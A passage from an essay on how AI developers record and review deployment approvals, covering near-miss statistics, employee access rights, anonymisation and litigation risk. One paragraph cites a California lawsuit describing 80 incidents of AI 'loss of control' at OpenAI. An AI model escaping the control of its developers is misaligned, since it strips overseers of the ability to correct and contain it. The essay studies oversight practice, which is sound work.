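Suppose near misses follow 40% of approvals made in the last three days before a planned launch and 20% of the rest. Analysts would need about 80 approvals of each kind to detect this difference, the same number as for comparing two people, but they could pool approvals from every approver at every developer. People would also have less reason to game the result than a personal ranking. A company might still hide deadline pressure by moving the official launch date whenever a test ran late, so the dataset should keep the original date.

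### Who may read the records

An approver may have a legal right to see the records of her forecasts and her reviewers' comments. In Europe, data protection law generally lets employees see personal data that their employer holds about them. The EU's highest court has ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers count as the candidate's personal data, and reviewers' written opinions of an approver probably would too. European law also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, so a company couldn't safely cut someone's pay based on a Brier score without human involvement. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, employees of large companies have had rights to see and correct their personal information since 2023.

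Removing names offers little protection when a company has two or three approvers and everyone knows who handled the last release. Pooling data from several developers would help if a trusted body held the names separately. Some airlines keep crew names separate from the data that aircraft record automatically. A representative of the pilots' union can link an unusual landing to a crew and talk to them, while managers see only the overall pattern. An outside assessor could hold the names for AI developers. METR (2026) already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality to protect developers' secrets, and the strictest level limits access even within METR.

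Lawyers may object to decision records more strongly than the staff. In an American civil case, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents. Privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts or ordinary business records. A record that shows an approver overriding a warning would be valuable to anyone suing the company.

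In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how carefully it searched for problems. Even so, its use in a legal accusation might lead a cautious lawyer at another developer to advise staff to write less down.

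Under a 2005 US federal law, hospitals can send reports of errors and near misses to certified patient safety organisations, and courts generally can't order the hospitals to hand those reports over. The law doesn't protect a patient's original medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what her doctors did.

A similar law for AI could protect near-miss reports and blind reviewers' ratings while leaving the original decision record open to courts. Staff could then report a near miss without giving evidence against themselves, and a company couldn't hide an approval by filing it as safety research. Approvers would still write their records with a future lawsuit in mind. Some would write less candidly, and others might take a tester's warning more seriously because a judge could read their answer.
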